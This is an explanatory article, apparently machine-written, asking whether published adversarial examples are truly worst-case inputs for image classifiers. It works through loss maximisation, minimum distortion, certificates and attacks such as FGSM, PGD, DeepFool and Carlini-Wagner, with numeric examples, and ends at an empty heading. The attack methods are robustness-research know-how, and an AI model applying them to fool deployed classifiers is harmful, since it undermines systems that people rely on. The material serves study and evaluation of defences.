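# Are adversarial examples in the research literature worst-case inputs?

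## Adversarial examples and three meanings of "worst case"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. The model classifies the original correctly but puts the altered copy in a quite different category, although a person can see no difference between the two. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since 2013, and since 2014 they have often called the alterations "worst-case". Literally, the term means that no other permitted alteration would have been worse. Whether that is true of a given example depends on how one ranks the alterations and how thoroughly anyone has searched them.

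### Images, classifiers and the size of a change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Each greyscale image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A colour photograph has three numbers for each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list x and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers in this research are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples.

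Training lowers a loss, a number L(x, y) that is large when the model does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is computed by converting the model's scores into probabilities and taking minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

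The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original, so it too is a list with one number for each value in the image. A norm measures its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the ordinary length of the list as a vector, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If a perturbation changes three values by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02 and leaves the rest alone, its size is 0.02 in L∞, 0.03 in L2 and 0.05 in L1.

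The budget ε is the largest change the researcher allows, and the changes it permits depend on the chosen norm. A budget of 0.1 in L∞ permits a shift of a tenth of the brightness range in all 784 values of a digit image, while the same budget in L1 permits that shift in only one value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumption behind any such limit, which is that a change that is small under the chosen norm does not alter what the picture shows and so should not alter the answer.

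### Where the phrase comes from

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in 2013, while they were studying how stable image-recognition networks are. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and, instead of adding random noise, used an optimisation method to adjust the pixels until the answer changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the problem they set themselves. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the altered image x′ that would

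minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂², subject to f(x′) = l and every pixel value staying between 0 and 1.

That is hard to solve directly, because f(x′) jumps from one label to another and doesn't show how near the next jump is. So they minimised a smoother quantity, c·‖x′ − x‖₂² plus a loss that falls as the model gets closer to answering l, and searched for the constant c that gave the smallest successful change. Therefore, even the first adversarial examples of this kind came from an approximate search.

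Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered pictures were so close to the originals that the eye could not tell them apart. Networks with other architectures or training images often got the same altered picture wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with a similar, independent discovery that a malicious perturbation can make an input evade a neural network or a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

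Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the word "worst-case". Their abstract defines an adversarial example as an item from the dataset changed by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", so that the model gets it wrong with high confidence. They measured "small" in L∞ because digital images often keep only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to a change that the camera would have discarded. In their most famous picture, a perturbation with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of that encoding, made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a panda a gibbon. They computed the perturbation in a single step from the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input value.

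In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change to the input that produced it. The 2014 paper instead fixed the size of the change and looked for the most damaging change of that size. Researchers now use "worst-case" for both problems. Brau and colleagues, for instance, use the 2014 paper's term when they call adversarial examples the worst-case version of noisy inputs, but they describe finding the subtlest disturbance that breaks a system, which is the 2013 problem.

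### The highest loss within a budget

In the sense of the 2014 definition, the worst case for an input x with correct label y is

L*(x, ε) = max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The δ that reaches this maximum is the worst-case perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of training on it. The method looks for the weights that minimise the average of L* over the data, so training (the outer problem) lowers the loss that the attack (the inner problem) raises.

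Random tests hardly ever catch rare failures, which is one reason to want a maximum even though an average over random noise is far easier to get. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may still find it.

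The maximum runs only over perturbations, and the inputs come from an ordinary test set. The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, the share of those inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because this figure is an average over inputs, a model can score well and still have some inputs that are very easy to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ budget of 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

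### The nearest error

The 2013 problem needs no budget. Once any wrong label will do, it becomes

r(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The perturbation that reaches this minimum leads to the nearest error, and its size, r(x), is the minimum distortion. r(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. If the model already gets x wrong, r(x) is zero.

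The two problems are linked because an error exists within the budget exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore write the robust accuracy at ε as the share of inputs with r(x) > ε, and trace a curve by increasing ε. The minimum distortions of all test inputs determine the robust accuracy at every budget, but the robust accuracy at one budget gives only the number of distortions above it.

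The nearest error and the worst-case perturbation are still different, as a small example shows. Suppose a model takes two numbers, a and b, and answers "yes" when 3a + b is above zero. For one input, the sum is 0.4 and "yes" is correct. Lowering both numbers by 0.1 brings the sum to zero, which is just enough to change the answer. No smaller L∞ change can do this, so the minimum distortion is 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, the worst-case perturbation lowers both numbers by 0.2, and the sum falls to −0.4. If the model turns its sum into a probability with the standard logistic function, the loss is 0.51 at the original input, 0.69 at the nearest error and 0.91 at the worst case. The two perturbations point in the same direction in this model, but they may not in a neural network, because its decision boundary bends.

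With more than two classes, loss is also a less reliable guide to error. Suppose that at one point within the budget the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. The answer is right and the loss is 0.92. At another point it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. If these are the two points with the highest loss, a perfect search for the highest loss returns the first, which the model gets right, and misses the error at the second. If the highest loss is below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the correct label has more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so there is no error to find. For ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) means that the correct label has a probability below a tenth, so some other label must be ahead of it. Between these two values, the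 loss alone does not determine whether the answer is right.

### The most harmful input

Outside this literature, the worst case for a system usually means the most harmful thing that could happen to it in use, which need not involve a small change to a test-set photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, which is broad enough to cover this meaning. The limits on the attacker then depend on the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

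The difference matters in malware detection. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker needs a program that evades the detector and still does its damage, and that it may not matter whether the program resembles an earlier one. A defender may also care a great deal about malicious software that passes as harmless and not at all about the reverse, but cross-entropy does not distinguish between the two errors. There is no standard formula for the most harmful input, as there is for L* and r, because someone would first have to specify which inputs can occur and how bad each mistake would be.

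### What a search can prove

In this field, an attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. A successful attack produces an altered input, and anyone can confirm the error by running the model on it. A failed attack doesn't show whether the model is robust at that input or the search missed a better perturbation, the two possible explanations given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning.

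Attacks therefore bound the true worst case from one side. Some permitted perturbation produces the loss that an attack reaches within the budget, so the maximum loss is at least that high. Likewise, the smallest successful change that an attack finds is at least as large as the minimum distortion. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, notes that this is the wrong side for security. An attacker wants an upper bound on the smallest change that will fool a model, but a guarantee needs a lower bound.

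The same holds for whole test sets, where attacks can only underestimate the error rate and overestimate robust accuracy. The size of the gap depends partly on how the results of different attacks are combined. Many papers ran several attacks and reported the highest error rate from any one of them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended keeping the strongest result for each input and then averaging. If each of a hundred attacks fools the model on a different hundredth of the test set, no single attack has an error rate above 1%, yet every input has an adversarial example. The per-input figure is still a lower bound on the true error rate, since every attack may miss the same perturbation. Scionis and colleagues similarly complain that, with the standard set of attacks used in 2026, there is no way to tell whether high robust accuracy comes from a strong defence or a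 weak attack.

Certificates give a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer. Brau and colleagues describe a kind that takes very little computation. Suppose the list of scores never moves more than K times as far as the input, with both distances measured in L2, and the winning score leads the runner-up by m. The smallest change in the scores that removes this lead lowers the winner by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, which moves the list of scores by m/√2. No perturbation smaller than m/(√2·K) can therefore change the answer. This kind of certificate shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a model that is wrong about x gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified region.

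The number K has to be a proven limit, because an estimate can make a fragile model look highly robust. Goodfellow showed this for CLEVER, a scoring method that estimates a quantity of this kind from the model's gradients at randomly sampled points.

Certificates have the opposite weakness to attacks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states it in general terms: when a certificate holds, the answer is stable throughout the region, but when the method cannot issue one, the model is not necessarily vulnerable. The proof may simply have been too loose. For the highest loss, the corresponding upper bound comes from a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler problem whose maximum is at least as high, as the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains. The true values then lie between what an attack achieves and what a proof excludes:

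loss reached by an attack ≤ L*(x, ε) ≤ bound from a relaxation

certified size ≤ r(x) ≤ size of an attack's successful perturbation

An exact verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists, can close these gaps, though the computation required becomes very large as networks grow. Nearly all published adversarial examples come from attacks, and an attack alone doesn't show how far its result is from the true value. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that one can never be certain a given attack has found the most adversarial example. In which of the three senses are published adversarial examples worst-case inputs, and how close do they come?

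## How the input gradient is used to build a perturbation

An attacker who knows a model's weights can compute the input gradient instead of trying perturbations at random. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the image. Most attacks in the literature start from these slopes. They differ in how often they recompute the gradient, and in whether they search for the highest loss within a limit on the perturbation's size or for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

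### The gradient with respect to the input

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in such networks, runs the model forwards once to get the loss, then works back through the layers to the image. At each layer, it uses the chain rule of calculus to convert the loss's sensitivity to the layer's output into its sensitivity to the layer's weights and input. One forward and one backward pass therefore give the slope of the loss with respect to every input value. Changing each value separately and rerunning the model would take 784 extra runs for an MNIST digit and 268,203 for a 299-by-299-pixel colour picture.

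Training and attacks use the same backward pass, but training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes one image to raise the loss. Chan (2020) draws this contrast in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*.

A model with three inputs shows the difference. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), it has no bias (a constant added to the score), and the input is x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). The score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. The model answers "yes" when the score is positive, and "yes" is correct here. The logistic function turns 0.3 into a probability of 0.574, so the loss is 0.554. At this point the loss has a slope of −0.426 with respect to the score. The score in turn changes by x₁ for each unit of the first weight and by w₁ for each unit of the first input, and likewise for the others, which gives two different gradients:

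with respect to the weights: −0.426 × (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) = (−0.170, −0.255, −0.085)

with respect to the input: −0.426 × (2, −1, 0.5) = (−0.851, 0.426, −0.213)

Training would raise all three weights, because it moves them against their gradient. An attacker instead moves the input along its gradient, lowering the first and third values and raising the second.

### The best perturbation for a linear approximation

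Write g for the input gradient. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in that value. This is the first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a flat slope around x. The image and its loss are given, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. That problem has an exact answer for each of the three norms.

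Under L∞, the values do not compete for the budget. Each may move by up to ε whatever the others do, and each contributes most by moving the full ε in the direction of its own slope:

δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁.

Under L2, a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·δ is never more than ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the two are equal only when δ points the same way as g. The best choice is therefore the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

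δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂.

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε. The predicted rise in loss per unit of change to an input value is the size of that value's slope, so the attacker does best to put the whole change into the value with the steepest slope. The predicted rise is then ε times the size of that slope. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any norm, the first-order rise is ε times the size of the gradient in the "dual" norm, which is L1 for an L∞ budget, L2 for L2 and L∞ for L1.

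### When the approximation is exact

In a linear model with two classes, a perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, with no approximation error. The loss rises as the score for the correct answer falls, so the perturbation that lowers this score most also gives the highest loss. The argument above, with w in place of g, shows that no perturbation within the budget can lower the score by more than ε‖w‖₁ under L∞, ε‖w‖₂ under L2, or ε times the largest absolute weight under L1. The three perturbations reach these limits, so each is the worst case for its norm.

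In the example, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, and the answer flips. The loss rises from 0.554 to 0.718. The first-order approximation predicts 0.703, which is slightly too low because the logistic loss is curved, even though the score is linear. The approximation still gives the perturbation that increases the loss most within the budget.

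The same rates give the distance to the nearest error. The score has to fall by 0.3 to reach the boundary, and under L∞ it falls by at most 3.5 per unit of budget, so the minimum distortion is 0.3/3.5 = 0.086. *Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives this formula and the one for L2, which divides by the ordinary length of w instead. Here that length is 2.29, so the minimum L2 distortion is 0.131. At exactly these distances the score is zero, and any further step makes the answer wrong. All the altered values stay between 0 and 1, so the pixel limits don't affect these results.

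| Norm | Worst case with a budget of 0.1 | Score afterwards | Change that reaches the boundary | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | (−0.086, 0.086, −0.086) | 0.086 |
| L2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.071 | (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029) | 0.131 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | (−0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 |

A perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can flip the answer only under L∞. The nearest error also depends on the norm. The L∞ solution has a Euclidean length of 0.148, so it is not the nearest error under L2. The L2 solution changes the first value by 0.114, so it is not the nearest under L∞.

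For a linear model with more than two classes, repeating the two-class calculation for every wrong class and taking the smallest perturbation still gives the exact nearest error. The highest cross-entropy loss is harder to find because its gradient mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them, and those weights change as the input moves. A single step along the gradient is therefore no longer guaranteed to give the worst case, even though every score is linear.

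### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the L∞ formula to neural networks as it stood and named the result the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The attacker runs the image through the model, backpropagates the loss to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each slope, and shifts every value by ε accordingly. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step, which lowers it.

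"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the method on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Because this model is linear and has only two classes, the method finds its true worst case. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same budget was also tested on the full ten-digit task with a maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

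The method approximates the loss everywhere within the budget using the slope at the centre. Whether that is reasonable depends on how close to linear the loss is over a distance of ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the approximation is exact only for infinitely small changes and that higher-order terms could dominate at realistic sizes, although the first-order term was the largest in their experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the slope changes only at the borders between them. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version would share a region. In the paper's tests they did not, and the path between them crossed more borders than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies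 the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. It does falsify the strict version, but counting borders does not measure how much the slope changes at each one. A path can cross many regions with nearly equal slopes, which would be consistent with both the border counts and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results.

The method is fast because it never corrects its perturbation. It moves every value by the full ε, except where a slope is exactly zero, although the loss may be highest where some values have moved less or in the opposite direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets it could not fool the model on every image, however large they made ε. An L∞ budget above 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so at such sizes a perturbation that causes an error almost always exists, and the method has stepped past it. Mądry,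 Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, strongly discourage using the method for either attack or defence.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already split the single gradient-sign step into several smaller ones. The L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017 also starts from a random point:

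1. Choose a point at random within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its slope.
4. Wherever a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Step 4 is the projection. Under L∞, this means clipping each value to its own limits. An attacker with more computing time can rerun the attack from other random starting points and keep the most damaging result. Without the random start, every run would produce the same perturbation.

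For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8/255 and 7 or 20 steps of 2/255. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 32.7%. PGD with the same budget reduced it to 4.1% in 7 steps and 3.5% in 20. A smaller network that they had trained on fast-gradient-sign examples correctly classified 90.9% of new examples of that kind but none of the PGD examples, so the one-step perturbations were far from the worst case for that network.

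PGD still treats the loss as linear, but only over a distance of α at a time. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget, because it climbs towards a local maximum, a point from which no small permitted move raises the loss, and a higher one may lie elsewhere. The step size and number of steps also limit how far a pixel can move. Permitted ranges are up to 0.6 wide, but forty steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4, so a pixel that starts at the bottom of a range of the full width cannot reach the top.

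### Minimum-norm attacks

The fast gradient sign method and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which search for the highest loss within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the two families as opposite ends of one trade-off, since a more confident mistake usually takes a larger perturbation. A PGD example may lie deep inside the wrong class, while a good minimum-norm example lies just across the decision boundary. Researchers usually score a fixed-budget attack by the share of images it fools at ε, and a minimum-norm attack by the mean or median size of its perturbations.

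Scionis and colleagues note that no formula gives the nearest error for a neural network, and Croce and Hein (2019) observe in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that exact methods do not scale to large networks. DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead treats the model as linear at each step. It computes the slope of each wrong class's score relative to the original answer's, works out which boundary would be nearest if those slopes stayed constant, and moves the input there. Because the real boundary bends, it recomputes the slopes and repeats until the answer changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to carry the input over the boundary. On the three-input model above, DeepFool would reach the boundary in one step.

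The procedure is greedy, and its inventors say that it may not converge to the smallest perturbation. Still, on one MNIST network it found smaller perturbations than the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues, averaging 0.20 of the image's L2 norm against 0.25, so the older examples were not the nearest errors. It also took 110 milliseconds instead of more than four seconds. The fast gradient sign method's perturbations averaged 1.0 on the same network, but the comparison is unfair to it because the sign step is not designed for L2, and every image was given the same ε, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them.

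### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took up the 2013 formulation again in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and showed that much depends on how one writes the problem down. For a chosen wrong label t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

The scores here are the ones the network produces before converting them to probabilities. With κ = 0, the setting for the smallest perturbations, f is zero once t has the highest score and positive until then. A larger κ requires a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the size of the penalty for not having reached t. Chan describes the attack as a soft version of the minimum-distance problem, where that penalty is in effect infinite.

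Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number v, so the optimiser can vary v freely without producing an invalid image. For a given c, they run gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They then try a smaller c if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed. When comparing formulations, they used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 steps in each. To avoid poor local minima, they also start from several random points no further from the original than the best example so far. Finally, they round the pixels to whole brightness levels and, if the rounding spoils the result, repair it one pixel at a time.

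The choice of f matters because the obvious alternative, cross-entropy, is very flat near a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large later on, when the optimiser moves quickly towards the wrong label without limiting the size of the perturbation. Cross-entropy was the worst of the seven objectives they compared, giving perturbations about three times the size of those from the best.

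Carlini and Wagner's attack needed another adjustment for the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent on this norm shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, then does the reverse. They instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it.

The L2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool on the same networks, averaging 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST and 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Under L∞, the advantage over repeated gradient-sign steps was small, and the simpler attack found slightly smaller perturbations for the easiest target labels on CIFAR-10. The L2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 attacks. Its search for c also doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation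 within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, but "best" here means the smallest the attack found with any c.

Carlini and Wagner define "worst case" from the attacker's point of view. They attack each image once for every wrong label, and call the label that needs the largest change the worst case and the one that needs the smallest the best case. Their best-case figure therefore estimates the distance to the nearest error. On MNIST, the average L2 size of the change was 1.36 in the best case and 2.60 in the worst.

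Later attacks have combined features of the two families. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) presents an attack that searches for the most confident mistake within a budget ε, as PGD does, but adjusts ε as it runs to bring the example close to the decision boundary.

### Are first-order attacks universal?

All these attacks are first-order, meaning they use the model's outputs and gradients but no information about curvature. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the best attack of this kind. A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, so the result could depend heavily on where the search starts. They tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and running it until the loss stopped rising. They used both ordinarily trained networks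 and networks trained on PGD examples.

For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, but the runs had reached many separate peaks in the loss. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the first-order approximation gives a lower loss.

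From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which requires security only against opponents with limited computing power. They argued that restricting attackers to first-order methods is the corresponding limit in machine learning, since nearly all its optimisation relies on those methods.

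Extra searching can still help when PGD runs reach similar loss values, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the network's answer is wrong. On their MNIST network trained to resist PGD, accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps. As further support, they reported that this network and a similar one for CIFAR-10 also withstood other attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% against 20-step PGD and 46.8% against an attack with Carlini and Wagner's objective. But they also used PGD to optimise that objective, so the test changed only the loss, not the search method.

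Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, and random starts are a weak way to rule them out in 784 dimensions. If PGD reaches a peak only when 20 particular pixels all start in the correct half of their range, about one start in a million qualifies, so 100,000 starts would miss the peak about 91% of the time. The conjecture also compares PGD only with other gradient-based searches, so it could be true even if they all miss the worst case. Later sections test the conjecture with exact verifiers on small networks and stronger attacks on large ones.

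## Why many small changes add up in high dimension

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each brightness value by about 3% of its range. That was enough for PGD to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify nearly every image. No single value has much influence on the network's answer, but the perturbation changes all 3,072 at once, each in the direction that raises the loss.

### Aligned and random changes to a linear score

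Take a linear score with d weights, each equal to m or −m. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change then contributes −εm, and since all the contributions have the same sign, the score falls by

εm·d.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The contributions are +εm or −εm with equal probability, so most of them cancel. The variance of their sum is d times the variance of one contribution, which is ε²m², so the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

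εm·√d.

Both perturbations move every value by exactly ε, so they are equally large under any norm. The aligned one has √d times the typical effect of the random one. That factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10, and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 784 aligned changes move the score by 0.39, while 784 random ones typically move it by 0.014.

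In general, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which equals √d only if all the weights are equally large. Real weights differ in size, so the factor is lower. For normally distributed weights it is about 0.8√d, or 22 for MNIST. If a handful of pixels carried nearly all the weight, the factor would be small even for a large image.

The same thing happens under L2. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin point out in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that two random directions in high dimension are almost always nearly perpendicular. A random perturbation in d dimensions therefore has only a tiny component along the gradient, typically 1/√d of its length. Even partial knowledge of the gradient helps a great deal. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an attacker who can only combine k random directions. For a linear score, the best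 combination has about √(k/d) of the full effect of a perturbation along the gradient. They cite an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates and succeeds more than 98% of the time. With 1,665 directions out of 150,528, the best combination has about a tenth of the full effect, which is 41 times the effect of a single random direction.

### Weights that shrink as images grow

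Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the effect of an aligned perturbation can grow in proportion to d. This assumes that the weights keep the same average size however many there are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the assumption. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, so with weights of a fixed size its output would grow with the number of inputs. To prevent this, standard training procedures start from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the aligned shift is

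ε · (1/√d) · d = ε√d.

The typical random shift is ε · (1/√d) · √d = ε, which does not depend on d. In such a model, a larger image increases the effect of aligned changes but not the effect of noise.

| Images | Values, d | Aligned shift ÷ random shift | Aligned shift relative to MNIST, fixed weights | Aligned shift relative to MNIST, weights of size 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
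| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 192 | 13.9 |

The √d rule also holds for the other norms, provided the budget allows the same typical change per value at every image size. Under L2, for instance, this budget must grow as √d, while the gradient's length stays constant.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the rule for freshly initialised deep networks, both fully connected and convolutional, built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). They assume that the weights are independent, with mean zero and the usual variance, and that each unit is active half the time. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A wider network has more paths but smaller weights along each one. These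 effects cancel exactly, so the mean squared slope is 1/d whatever the depth and width. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

Training makes the weights depend on each other, so the proof no longer applies and the question has to be settled by experiment. The team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. After training, the L1 norm of the input gradient still grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Training on PGD examples slowed this growth. When the perturbations allowed in training were large enough, the growth disappeared, but at about that point accuracy began to fall.

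Copying pixels adds no information, so the images cannot explain the extra vulnerability. A network that began by averaging each block of copies would be exactly as hard to attack under L∞ as the same network on the original images. Ordinary training didn't produce that solution, but PGD training came close. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way in a second experiment, which started with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and shrank them.

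### One gradient step in a random network

A steep slope at the original image does not guarantee an error, because the slope may flatten out before the answer changes. Two theorems from 2021 rule out this flattening for networks with random weights.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer whose answer is the sign of its output f(x). They scale the input to length √d, so that its values have a typical size of 1. With high probability, the output is then no larger than some constant, and the gradient is no shorter than another constant, however large d is. The gradient also hardly changes within any distance much shorter than √d. The output therefore falls almost linearly along the gradient, and a single step of constant length takes it through zero. Relative to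 the input, the size of that step is

‖η∇f(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ ≤ C/√d,

where η is the step size, with its sign chosen to move the output towards zero, and C depends on how high a probability one asks for. The result needs a fixed input, random untrained weights, and a hidden layer that is neither very narrow nor exponentially wide in d.

The near-constant gradient also means that no perturbation within this neighbourhood can change the output much more than a gradient step of the same length. A gradient step just long enough to cause an error is therefore close to the nearest error under L2, so for these networks the approximate search nearly finds the worst case.

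In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extend the theorem to any fixed number of layers, with a constant C that grows with depth. Layer widths may differ considerably, provided the narrowest is not too small compared with the widest. Some limit on depth is necessary. They also prove that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, the random network computes almost the same output for every input and so has no adversarial examples.

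They leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear. Dohmatob and colleagues partly address this by showing that their conditions for small adversarial perturbations hold in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights from their starting values. Bastounis and colleagues call the random-weight setting "somewhat artificial", which is fair, because random weights have nothing to do with the image and training is meant to change that.

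### Rare errors that lie close to most points

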